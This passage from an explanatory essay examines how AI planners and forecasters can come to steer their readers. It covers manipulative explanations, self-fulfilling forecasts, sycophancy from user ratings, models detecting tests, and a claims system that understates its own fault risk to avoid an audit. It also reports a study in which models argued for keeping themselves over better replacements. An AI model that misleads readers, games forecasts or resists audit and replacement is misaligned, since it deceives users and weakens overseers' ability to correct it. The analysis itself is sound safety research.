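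Chen and colleagues solve this by choosing the action partly at random and dividing the payment for each forecast by the probability of choosing the action it concerns. Suppose the manager will hire B with probability 0.95 and A with probability 0.05. An expert's score for her forecast about A is multiplied by 20 if A gets the job, and her score for B by about 1.05 if B does. The small chance of a payment and the large multiplier cancel out, so her expected payment no longer depends on whom the manager is likely to hire, and she does best by forecasting honestly about both developers.

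They also prove that honest forecasts are uniquely best only if every action has some chance of being taken. Reducing that chance increases the largest possible payout, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A probability of 1 in 1,000, for example, means a multiplier of 1,000. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a market by trading securities, with the same expected payoffs, but the action must still be chosen partly at random. A manager can perhaps accept occasionally hiring the weaker developer, but a council would probably not let a random draw decide to keep people at home during a severe flood.

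Statisticians use the same division to recover causal effects from records. The council evacuated before 80% of severe floods and 5% of mild ones. Dividing by these probabilities makes each of the 16 evacuations before a severe flood count as 1.25 floods, and each of the 4 before a mild one count as 20. The weighted total is 20 severe floods and 80 mild ones, as in the full record, and the average number of deaths is (20 × 17 + 80 × 2) / 100 = 5. The calculation needs the right probabilities, so unrecorded cracks in the flood wall would make it unreliable too. It would also fail if the council had evacuated before every severe flood, because the records would then contain no severe flood for which people stayed.

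### Who carries out the plan, and what they know

Even with the conditional forecast set aside, do(plan p is carried out) doesn't specify whose actions the intervention fixes. An evacuation involves a council that orders it, police who direct traffic, and residents who leave. If the intervention fixes the council's vote, some residents will ignore the order, and their deaths count against the plan. If it fixes the residents' actions, everyone leaves by definition. One plan therefore has several execution values, depending on whose actions the predictor takes as given.

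The prediction also requires an assumption about what these people believe. If their movements change but their beliefs don't, the residents would drive into the hills thinking it was an ordinary day, and many would leave their medicines at home. It is more realistic to assume that they leave because they have become convinced a flood is coming, but that requires a further assumption about what convinced them. If the predictor fills in the most likely explanation, that the river is visibly rising, it is making the conditional forecast again.

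They might instead have read the software's report. The forecast then depends on whether they know that a machine wrote it, how far they trust machines, and how the report is worded, so the execution value includes some effects of delivery. A designer can exclude these effects by supposing that the order came through the usual channels and that nobody has seen the report. This is a fiction, but it does no harm if the police direct traffic the same way regardless of who wrote the plan.

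### Plans that depend on how they are delivered

For some plans, the fiction that everyone complies is harmful. Suppose the best evacuation plan has the town leave in four waves, one district at a time, so that the roads stay clear. This works well if everyone waits their turn, but when residents of the last district hear that they are last, they may get into their cars at once and block the roads for everybody. A planner that supposes all residents follow the plan rules this out, so it gives the plan an excellent score however little they trust the council. Such a planner may keep recommending plans that need more trust than the town has, even though it doesn't deceive anyone.

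Trust can also be part of what makes a plan work. A therapist may tell a patient to remind herself during a panic attack that the attack is harmless and will pass. A patient who recites the words without believing them has arguably not carried out the plan. If believing them is part of the plan, the predictor has to assume that the patient does, but leave out how she came to believe them.

The obvious remedy for the evacuation in waves is to intervene only on the council and its staff and predict what residents will do. This makes the forecast more realistic, but it also gives the planner a reason to choose what residents hear. The same thing happens with the earlier diet example if the candidate plans are things doctors can do, such as handing each patient a leaflet. When the software wrote to patients directly, the 0.35 for the truthful text about the diet and the 0.71 for the text with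 the false warning were delivery values. They become execution values when doctors deliver the text.

A planner that ranks plans by execution value therefore has no incentive to mislead the people whose actions it takes as given, but it may have a strong incentive to recommend misleading everyone else. However, the doctors see the leaflet before any patient does and can refuse to hand it out.

Secret plans have the opposite problem, because delivery can ruin them. A finance ministry's plan to devalue its currency on a Friday night may be sound if traders learn of it on Saturday but disastrous if the report leaks on Wednesday. Its execution value is well defined only if the question specifies who knows about the plan and when. Sometimes even the people who carry out a plan must not have read it. In a surprise fire drill, for example, the staff are supposed to think the alarm may be real.

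A plan can also include its own delivery. An example is "Read this page to the end, then do whatever seems best to you." Nobody can carry out this plan without reading the page, so its execution value is the page's delivery value. If the page is the leaflet with the false warning, the plan scores 0.71. "Keep to the diet" scores higher, at 0.80, because the planner can suppose the behaviour that the lie is meant to produce. But where no list of steps can cover what may come up, as in a difficult negotiation, the open-ended plan might score highest, and the planner would then be choosing the page for its effect on the reader. Banning plans that refer to their own text would prevent this, but it would also exclude some useful plans, such as working through a course that the software has written. Supposing that nobody reads the answer would also rule out such plans, because nobody could then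 carry them out.

### A complete planning question

A question to a planner is well posed when it specifies the event to suppose, the time at which it happens, whose actions it fixes, what those people believe about the plan and its source, who else knows, and what the planner may infer. For the river town, it might read:

> Suppose the council's staff start carrying out plan p at six this evening, believing that the county has ordered it. The fact that they have started is not evidence about the river. Residents hear the usual siren and respond as they normally would. Nobody has read the software's report. How many people will have died by Sunday?

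The software has to use the same wording of this question for every plan it compares, including staying put. If "staying" meant whatever the council would do without advice, the forecast for staying would include the engineer's judgement, while the forecast for evacuating would not.

The question still assumes that the staff don't know the plan came from software, which is probably false. If knowing would make them work less carefully, the forecast is too optimistic. The council could change the question to assume that they know, but if it also assumes that they have read the report, the report's wording can again affect the score. A compromise is to assume that the staff know software wrote the plan but have seen only a list of steps in a fixed format. The software still chooses the steps, though, and one of them may be an announcement to the residents.

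## How a system that rates plans can come to steer its readers

A carefully worded planning question specifies what the predictor should estimate. But the text readers see may also depend on other scores, such as a rating of the explanation, the accuracy of earlier forecasts, or a company's figures on which version of its software customers prefer. If one of these scores depends on how readers react, the system can come to steer readers, even though its designers meant to rank plans only by what carrying them out would do.

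### The argument that a capable planner will steer

The argument has four steps:

1. Good plans require a good model of people.
2. That model can also predict how readers will react to the system's output.
3. A search through many outputs can find some that score well because of the reactions they cause.
4. A planner that keeps the best-scoring output therefore selects for readers' reactions.

Software can lay out the wiring of a chip without a model of people, but an evacuation plan works only if residents respond to the siren, so the planner has to predict whether they will. Even a recipe for a new drug has to be one that the chemists who read it can follow. To find plans that a human overseer can carry out, the system has to model how that person thinks. In 2012 Yudkowsky listed this need among the risks to assess before building a planning oracle.

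A predictor that can estimate how a council responds to petitions and newspaper stories can probably also estimate how it will respond to a computer's report. The system can do this before it chooses a report, by predicting what would follow from printing each possible report in turn, just as Karnofsky's program goes through its list of actions. However, if the planner ranks plans only by what would happen if the council's staff carried them out, the predictor's estimates of how councillors respond to reports have no effect on the ranking.

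A search can select outputs for their effect on readers only if the score depends on how readers react. In the diet example, a search for the highest execution value neither favors nor penalizes the text with the false warning, however many texts it examines. If the candidates are complete texts, the truthful one and the false one tie at 0.80, and the choice may depend on which the program generated first. Printing only the steps, in a fixed format, removes the tie.

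If the score does depend on readers' reactions, a larger search makes steering more likely. Suppose 1 in 10,000 candidate reports scores higher than every honest report because it misleads readers. A planner that examines 100 random candidates has about a 1% chance of finding such a report, while one that examines 100,000 will almost certainly find one. Nobody has to program either planner to deceive, because a misleading report will be chosen whenever it has the highest score. Honest reports from a planner with a small search are therefore weak evidence that a planner with the same scoring rule and a larger search will also be honest.

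### Whether a tool has a reason to trick its user

Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to trick its user amounts to saying that the score doesn't depend on how people react to the recommendation. This is true of the ranking if the output of `prediction_function` is calculated on the assumption that people carry out the action.

Yudkowsky replied that "Just make suggestions" is an English phrase and doesn't specify a program. He described the adviser as a program that takes input from a webcam, sends output to a monitor, and optimises a criterion that depends on some combination of the monitor, the people looking at it and the rest of the world. Whether such a program misleads anybody depends on that criterion, even if the program is called a planning oracle. He counted four parts that Karnofsky's design left unexplained: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, searching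 for plans, and explaining the result.

How a planner searches matters because no program can examine every option in a hard problem. Even route planners use search shortcuts, some of which guarantee only that a route is at most a known multiple as long as the shortest one. The shortcut then affects which of several nearly equal routes the driver sees. A general planner would have far more nearly equal plans to choose from, so its scoring rule alone wouldn't determine which plan readers see.

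The two positions are compatible. Ranking by execution value gives a planner no reason to deceive the people whose actions it takes as given, but somebody still has to show that a particular program ranks this way and that nothing else in it selects outputs for their effects. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain. His examples concern criteria a designer might adopt with good intentions, and the most tempting ones apply to the explanation.

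### Explanations chosen for their effect on the reader

Suppose planning software recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer. People can't work out whether the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to trust the software's prediction. Yudkowsky imagined that after a dozen such answers, people would add a requirement to the scoring rule that plans be understandable. Whether a plan is understandable depends on the reader, so the score would then depend on how the reader reacts to the plan.

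The story of the patient driven to suicide by a false prognosis, which Yudkowsky took from the LessWrong commenter Viliam_Bur, shows how such a score can fail. The software reports that death is unavoidable and that its report is 99.999% reliable. The prognosis was wrong only in calling the death unavoidable, and nobody will ever find that out. The result could count as a success under a score for the accuracy of the patient's beliefs, because he expected to die soon and did.

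With the story's careless scoring rule, a planner that ranked plans by execution value might openly recommend suicide. The patient would see that the software had misunderstood him and would ask again. A planner that used the same rule but ranked outputs by delivery value would give that recommendation a low score, because hardly any patient would follow it. It would keep searching until it found a text whose effect on the patient scored well, and the fault in the rule would stay hidden from him.

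A more careful rule would still have to specify which beliefs count. Suppose the software scores each possible explanation of an evacuation plan by predicting how many of ten questions the councillors would then answer correctly. A full explanation mentions new cracks in the flood wall, which alarm the councillors so much that they take in little else and get six right. If the explanation omits the cracks, they get eight right but miss the question about the wall. The software therefore leaves out the cracks, although they may be what the council most needs to know about. Giving the question about the wall more weight helps only if the designers knew in advance that it would matter.

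Scoring explanations by readers' satisfaction is easier, because the software can collect ratings, but it is worse. Councillors may well prefer a report that doesn't mention the two people who die because of the evacuation itself. Yudkowsky added that if the score is how happy the reader ends up, the system would be rewarded for persuading people to take drugs. The council's recommended plan may still have the highest execution value, so someone who checked only the plan would find nothing wrong.

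### Plans that persuade their own readers

Printing plans in a fixed format without an explanation doesn't prevent steering if the plan contains steps aimed at the reader. Suppose the council asks for a plan to protect the town over the next ten years. The predictor takes the actions of the council's engineers as given and estimates what everyone else will do. A flood wall would save ten lives, but the council would have to vote for the money next spring. If the engineers only submit the costs, the vote passes with probability 0.4, so this plan saves four lives on average.

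In another plan, the engineers take the councillors to the graves of people who died in the last severe flood and publish the maintenance costs only after the vote. The vote then passes with probability 0.8, and the plan saves eight lives on average. A planner that ranks by execution value recommends this plan, although the plan manipulates the council that asked for it.

The councillors can read these steps and cross them out, whereas a patient who believes a lie can do nothing about it. But spotting them gets harder as plans get longer. In a plan with 400 steps, a site visit and a publication date may both look routine.

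The designers could also word the question so that it treats the councillors' votes as fixed. Persuading the councillors then wouldn't raise a plan's score, but the planner may recommend a wall that no council would pay for. One compromise is to assume that the councillors vote as they would after reading an accurate summary of the costs and benefits. Visiting the graves and delaying publication would then add nothing to a plan's score. However, the designers would have to define an accurate summary, and the forecast could be wrong if the council votes after reading something else.

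### Forecasts that change the outcome

A planner usually states how likely its recommended plan is to succeed, and this forecast can affect the result. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts of traffic and share prices can also be performative, because drivers and traders act on them.

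Suppose the river town needs volunteers to build a sandbag barrier before a flood, and the volunteers see the software's forecast of the probability that the town will finish in time. If the forecast is below 0.5, many of them think the effort is hopeless and stay home, and the probability is 0.30. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, enough of them come to raise the probability to 0.95. Two forecasts, 0.30 and 0.95, are therefore self-consistent, meaning that they are still correct after people have reacted to them.

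A common way to score a forecast is to count success as 1 and failure as 0, then square the difference between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Probability of success after the forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

The forecasts of 0.30 and 0.95 are both correct, but 0.95 has less than a quarter of the expected error of 0.30. Even 0.60, which is wrong, has a smaller expected error than 0.30. If a company trains several predictors and keeps the one whose published forecasts had the smallest errors, it will tend to keep one that published 0.95, even if none of the predictors has a goal.

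The town benefits in this case, but selection for accuracy favours outcomes that are easy to predict, even when those outcomes are bad. Suppose the barrier had a 0.60 chance of holding after a forecast of 0.5 or more and a 0.02 chance after a lower one. The two self-consistent forecasts would be 0.60, with an expected squared error of 0.24, and 0.02, with an error of about 0.02. Selection for accuracy would favour the forecast of 0.02, which keeps the volunteers at home and makes a flood almost certain.

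### Scoring rules when forecasts have effects

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. This assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Most work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, and John McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

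*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. In the paper, f(p) is the probability that the forecaster assigns to the event after forecasting p. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one such forecast exists. Yet the forecast with the best expected score is generally not self-consistent, even when there is only one self-consistent forecast.

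A coin-flipping example in Perdomo and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose the probability of heads after a forecast of p is f(p) = 0.70 + 0.1 × (p − 0.5). The only self-consistent forecast is about 0.722, and its expected squared error is 0.2006. A forecast of 0.75 raises the probability of heads only to 0.725, so it is wrong by 0.025, but its expected squared error is slightly lower, at 0.2000. The exaggerated forecast makes heads more likely and the outcome therefore easier to predict, which reduces the expected error by more than the exaggeration adds to it.

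The incentive can be much stronger. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money, and the customers read the forecast. The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, though the difference between them matters to the customers and the bank. A false forecast scores better than either. If the AI announces that a run is certain, their formula gives a run with probability 0.946, and the expected squared error drops to 0.054.

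Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem in general. A rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when forecasts don't affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, there are situations where the only self-consistent forecast scores worse than some other forecast. They also show that if f is a random smooth function of a fairly general kind, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it rules out some outcome entirely.

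The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, if raising the forecast by 10 percentage points changes the probability by at most 1 point, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by at most 5 points. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated functions relating the forecast to the outcome probabilities, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. These were toy models, so the results only suggest how large the errors might be for a real forecaster.

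For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but any such rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. When several forecasts are self-consistent, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest of them. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given amount of influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation in yes-or-no questions, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

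Another approach treats the outcomes as fixed while adjusting the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues study repeated retraining, in which developers publish a model's forecasts, fit the model to the outcomes that followed, and publish again. If the sandbag software first forecasts 0.40, the barrier succeeds 30% of the time, so retraining moves the forecast to 0.30, where it stays. If the software first forecasts 0.60, the forecast ends up at 0.95. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles when the loss function is well behaved and the model's influence is small enough, but it can fail to settle otherwise. Oesterheld and colleagues favour such methods because they lead to honest forecasts, and because accidents such as the starting point, rather than a goal, determine which self-consistent forecast the methods reach.

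A good forecasting record doesn't show how a predictor arrived at its forecasts. The sandbag forecasts of 0.30 and 0.95 are both calibrated, so an auditor who checked only calibration could not tell whether training had selected the forecast for its effect on the volunteers. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can satisfy a very demanding form of calibration on the outcomes it helps to bring about and still have the largest possible expected error.

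### Choosing between self-consistent forecasts

LawZero, the research organisation developing the AI design in Bengio and colleagues, has proposed its own way of handling self-consistent forecasts. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain that a predictor that ignores the effects of its forecasts will make systematic errors, but one that takes them into account may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts. They suggest asking the predictor only what would happen if it gave a specified answer q, and repeating the question for different values of q. They acknowledge that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

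Bengio and colleagues turn this into a condition on the number that the system releases:

q = Q(y | x, do(deployed answer = q))

Q is the predictor's probability for the event y in the context x. The condition is that the predictor's estimate must still equal the released number when the predictor assumes readers have received that number. In the first sandbag example, both 0.30 and 0.95 satisfy this condition.

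Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between these forecasts to the scaffold rather than the predictor. The scaffold is the ordinary program code that runs the predictor and decides what to release, and they require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit. One criterion they allow is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. This would select 0.95, because the volunteers then come and the town probably stays dry. This is steering, since the scaffold chooses an output for its effect on readers, but anyone who audits the code can see the rule.

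Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the forecast could instead be chosen without regard to its consequences, for example by picking the one that commits to the least about the future. This rule would select 0.30, which is closer to even odds, and the volunteers would stay at home. The two criteria come from the same organisation, four months apart, and lead to opposite results for the town. Choosing without regard to consequences removes the incentive to manipulate readers, but the forecast still affects them.

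In some cases, no forecast satisfies the condition. Suppose high forecasts make the volunteers complacent, so that the barrier has a 0.30 chance of success after a forecast of 0.5 or more and a 0.95 chance after a lower one. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to release the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the condition. Here that is 0.50, which is wrong by 0.20. A forecast of 0.49 would be wrong by 0.46, but it would bring out enough volunteers to raise the chance of success to 0.95. The system could print both conditional probabilities and explain what each depends on, but the volunteers would react to that report too. A different proposal is to score the predictor only on forecasts that nobody reads.

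### Versions that users prefer

Developers can introduce steering even if no score inside the software depends on readers. Suppose a company has two versions of its diet software. Both recommend the diet for its execution value of 0.80, but one tends to add the false warning because of an accident in training. The company gives each version to 1,000 patients, and 250 follow the truthful recommendation while 850 follow the one with the warning. If the company keeps the version that more patients follow, it has searched for the output with the greatest effect on readers. This search covers only two candidates, but a company that repeats it for every update examines many more.

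OpenAI has described a case in which users' preferences had an effect like this. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

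Users' preferences also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive response from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

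The account is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't establish how much of the change came from the ratings. ChatGPT also doesn't rank plans by execution value, though people do ask it whether to leave a job or stop taking a medicine. The events in the account could have happened without the model planning to win users over. Training rewarded answers that users rated highly, and OpenAI then released the version that users in the trial seemed to like. The company could correct the mistake quickly because the flattery was obvious enough that people noticed and complained. If a version had instead made its recommendations sound slightly more certain than they were, people might have seen it simply as an improvement.

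Bengio and colleagues see the same pressure in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, because it rewards answers for their effect on those people. They also warn that the pressure can arise less obviously when developers save several copies of a model during training and choose between them by the errors they make after deployment. Developers could choose the copy that published the forecast of 0.95 even if every step of its training had been harmless. Bengio and colleagues' design excludes both kinds of feedback from the predictor's training.

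### A goal that no score asked for

A system might also steer its readers even if its training scores didn't depend on their reactions, because training can teach things the designers didn't intend. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that people write in order to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a predictor trained on their text also learns how people pursue goals through language. A model that learned to write plans from consultants' reports might imitate their persuasive style and play down the drawbacks of its recommendations, as consultants often do.

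Training could also produce an inner optimiser, a system that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. Suppose developers train a planner on past plans with known results, which include only plans that somebody adopted. On these records, a planner that aims only to find good plans may do as well as one that also aims to get them adopted. Their outputs would differ only later, when the best plan is unpopular and a slanted report would get it approved.

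No one has shown that ordinary training would produce a planner with this particular goal. But inspecting the scoring rule can't exclude the possibility, because the rule may be the same whether or not the planner has the goal. Changing the readers while keeping the treatments the same could reveal the difference, unless the system behaves differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some current models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. If the system can do this, an inspector who sees no change in the output can't be sure that the output wouldn't change outside the test.

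## Plans that concern the AI system itself

A company may ask an AI planner about plans that concern the planner itself, such as whether to replace it, retrain it or give it more work. If an inspector suspects that the planner is steering its readers and wants to take it out of service to examine it, the company may also ask the planner whether the examination is worthwhile.

The predictor evaluates a flood plan by estimating how a river and a town will behave, but to evaluate a plan to keep using the system, it has to estimate the system's own outputs over the coming months. Running the system ahead of time wouldn't work, because that run would have to include the same forecast, which would include another, and so on. The predictor therefore has to use a rougher method, such as extrapolating from the system's record.

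### An audit of a claims system

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system that correctly handles 1,000 claims a week. Its predecessor, which is still installed, correctly handles 800. The insurer is considering auditing the current system for two weeks of a 13-week quarter. Engineers would repair any fault they found. The predecessor would handle claims during the audit, so the two systems would correctly handle 2 × 800 + 11 × 1,000 = 12,600 claims that quarter.

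The reason for an audit is that the system may have a hidden fault that spoils 30% of its work. If p is the chance of such a fault, the expected number of correct claims without an audit is:

13 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.3p) = 13,000 − 3,900p

The example works only if the fault is hard to detect. If a clerk could recognise a spoilt claim by rereading it, ten claims would be enough to test the system, because a faulty system has only a 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, chance of getting all ten right. The example therefore assumes that spoilt claims look normal until customers appeal months later.

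| Chance of a hidden fault (p) | Correct claims without an audit | Correct claims with an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 12,844 | 12,600 |
| 0.10 | 12,610 | 12,600 |
| 0.11 | 12,571 | 12,600 |
| 0.20 | 12,220 | 12,600 |

Skipping the audit gains 400 claims if there is no fault but loses 3,500 if there is one, so the best advice changes at p = 400/3,900, or about 0.103. A small error near this threshold does little harm, since the two plans are then almost equally good, but a large error can lose many claims.

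The threshold also depends on the period the manager asks about. Over a 52-week year with one audit at the start, it drops to 400/15,600, or about 0.026, because an undetected fault would do damage for four times as long. A system that estimates p at 0.05 should therefore recommend skipping the audit if she asks about the quarter, but recommend the audit if she asks about the year.

The manager can look up how many claims each system handles, but p is the system's assessment of itself, which she can't easily check. The fault might even affect the assessment. Suppose 15 out of 100 systems of this kind have had such a fault, and the faulty and sound ones all put p at 0.04. She then can't use that estimate to judge whether her own system is faulty. She should use 0.15, which gives 12,415 claims without an audit, and order the audit.

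### AI systems that work on their successors

The insurer is invented, but AI companies now use their models to develop new ones. Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

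The figure doesn't show how often Claude gives advice about Claude. But developing a new version presumably involves many questions of this kind, such as which of the current model's flaws to fix first or whether the new version is ready to replace it.

The 26% is Anthropic's own figure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. People can read only a small part of that work. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) were running at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a human.

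METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a related question, how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, could publish its highest-level conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers, so the public can't check it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

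### Why a system might advise against its own audit

Suppose the claims system estimates a 4% chance of a hidden fault and recommends skipping the audit. At least three explanations are possible.

The recommendation to skip the audit may be right, even though it spares the system an audit. The insurer wants correct claims, and the system is good at producing them. If 4 out of 100 systems with the same record would have the fault, skipping the audit is the better plan by 244 correct claims.

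The system may underestimate its own risk of having the fault. Perhaps 20 out of 100 such systems would have it. Skipping the audit would then mean losing an average of 380 claims, even though no part of the system chose the answer for its effect on the manager.

**Steering.** The system may estimate the risk at 20% but print 4% because the lower number keeps the auditors away. It would have a reason to do this only if its score were something other than the insurer's total of correct claims. When the risk is 20%, an audit raises that total, so even a planner that ranked outputs by delivery value would favor one that led the manager to order the audit.

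For example, the developers may have taken the score from the system's own log, which leaves out claims that the predecessor handles. The audit then scores 11,000, and skipping it scores higher whenever p is below 2,000/3,900, or about 0.51. A planner that ranked plans by execution value under this rule would recommend skipping the audit, but it might still print the 20%, so the manager could check the calculation herself and notice the mistake. A planner that ranked outputs by delivery value, however, would print whatever number persuaded her.

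Steering can also happen with the right score. Suppose the risk really is 4%, but nervous managers order an audit whenever the printed number is above 1%. Printing 0.5% would then lead to more correct claims, just as the false warning about the diet led to more recoveries.

The manager can't tell from the answer alone which explanation is true, because an accurate estimate, an honest mistake and a lie can all produce the same 4%. Auditing this one system wouldn't settle it either. If the true risk is 20%, an audit would turn up no fault four times out of five. Audits of a hundred similar systems would show whether the number of faults was closer to 4 or to 20, but they wouldn't show whether a wrong estimate was a mistake or a lie.

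To tell an honest mistake from an attempt to steer the decision, an inspector has to change what depends on the answer. She could ask for the estimate once when it will decide whether there is an audit, and again when the audit is already scheduled. A system that is honestly mistaken should give 4% both times, while one that is steering may give 20% once a low number can no longer prevent the audit. This won't work if the system treats both questions as a test.

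### One upgrade decision from both sides

Another way to test for self-favouring advice is to give a system the same decision from two positions. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with 23 language models. They told each model that a company was using it, showed it its own test scores and those of a possible replacement, and asked whether the company should switch. They then showed it the same scores but told it that it was the replacement. A small improvement may not be worth the trouble of switching, but a model that relies only on the scores should give the same advice in both positions.

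The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios from templates, with three to five standard tests in each. The replacement always had a higher average score, typically by about 2 percentage points and at most by 5. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended itself both when it was the model in use and when it was the replacement. The name refers only to this behaviour and doesn't imply that the models are conscious.

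The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, non-reasoning | 77.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

A model that answered at random would have a rate of 25%, so a rate in the twenties could be due to chance. But a random model would also recommend against itself in both positions 25% of the time. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did this in only 0.9% of scenarios, so chance is a poor explanation for its 54.8% rate.

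In one scenario, the replacement was better on all four tests, by 1.7 points on average. The model in use acknowledged this in its reasoning. It then decided to mention stability, interpretability and integration costs to argue for keeping itself, although the prompt contained no information about any of them. Its answer described the gains on two tests as less than 0.3 points, but one was 0.38.

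Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge the same scores as outside evaluators. In that role, the models often preferred to keep the old system when the improvement was small, so some reluctance to switch is reasonable. When gpt-oss-20b was the replacement, its choice matched its verdict as an outside evaluator in 81% of scenarios, compared with 51%, about chance level, when it was the system in use. The bias therefore came mainly from the model in use resisting replacement.

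In one variant, which resembles the audit example, the model in use was a known security risk that produced malicious code or unsafe dependencies more often than an equally capable replacement. The six models tested on it still had self-preservation rates between 31% and 78%.

Instructions reduced the bias but did not remove it. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Instruct fell from 76.6% to 48.3% when the researchers told the model to put the company's interests above its own, and to 32.1% when they told it to accept replacement. Longer reasoning also reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b was 69.8% with little reasoning and 37.9% with a lot.

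When a model gives opposite advice on the same numbers, at least one of its answers must be wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether the cause is error or steering. It looks like steering when the model collects arguments for keeping itself in its reasoning, but the prompt had given the model a role, and it may have been acting as the advocate the role seemed to require. Migliarini and colleagues say their rate measures models' revealed preferences, not their motives. They mention a similar dispute about shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that an AI agent had resisted shutdown, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda suggested that conflicting instructions might be the cause.

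A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either, because a system that accepted every replacement, good or bad, would also have one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended against itself in both positions in 23.7% of scenarios. In a separate test with real model names and published scores, it usually agreed to its own replacement, even by GPT-5, which had a lower score on a difficult science test (68.6% against 83.4%). Migliarini and colleagues suspect that Claude's safety training made it too deferential.

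The scenarios were also short and artificial, and some models noticed that they might be in a test. The researchers tried to suppress this awareness in one model by altering its internal activity, and its rate hardly changed, going from 56.7% to 56.2%. They couldn't do the same for Claude Haiku 4.5, which often mentioned its conflict of interest, so its low rate could reflect either fair judgement or good behaviour under observation. The newest model in the study's main comparison was GPT-5.2, and later models may behave differently.

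### Whether execution value must include the effects of the advice

One could argue that execution value and delivery value can't be separated when a plan concerns the system itself. The value of keeping the system depends on its outputs, including today's recommendation, and on what people do with them. A predictor that evaluates the plan would therefore have to count the effects of today's recommendation, so a planner that ranked plans by execution value would be choosing recommendations for their effects.

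This doesn't follow in the case of the audit. The predictor can suppose that the insurer has already adopted a plan, and that today's output was the same standard page whichever plan it adopted:

E[U | do(the insurer skips the audit), do(today's output is the standard page)]

The predictor still has to forecast the system's work over the next 13 weeks, including how people will respond to it. But today's output is the same for every plan, so it can't affect how the plans rank.

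Suppose an alarming report would lead the staff to take over the riskiest claims, which would avoid half the damage from a fault. At p = 0.10, this raises the expected result of skipping the audit from 12,610 to 12,805. A planner that ranks outputs by delivery value counts the extra 195 claims in favor of the alarming text, while one that holds today's output fixed does not. If moving the risky claims to the staff is a good idea, the planner can list it as a step so that the manager can see it and decide.

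The predictor must assume that a particular page reaches the manager, not that the program's calculation produces a particular answer. The same program will answer the same question next quarter, so a predictor that assumes the calculation produces "skip the audit" may predict that answer every quarter. The score for today's advice would then reflect a year of skipped audits.

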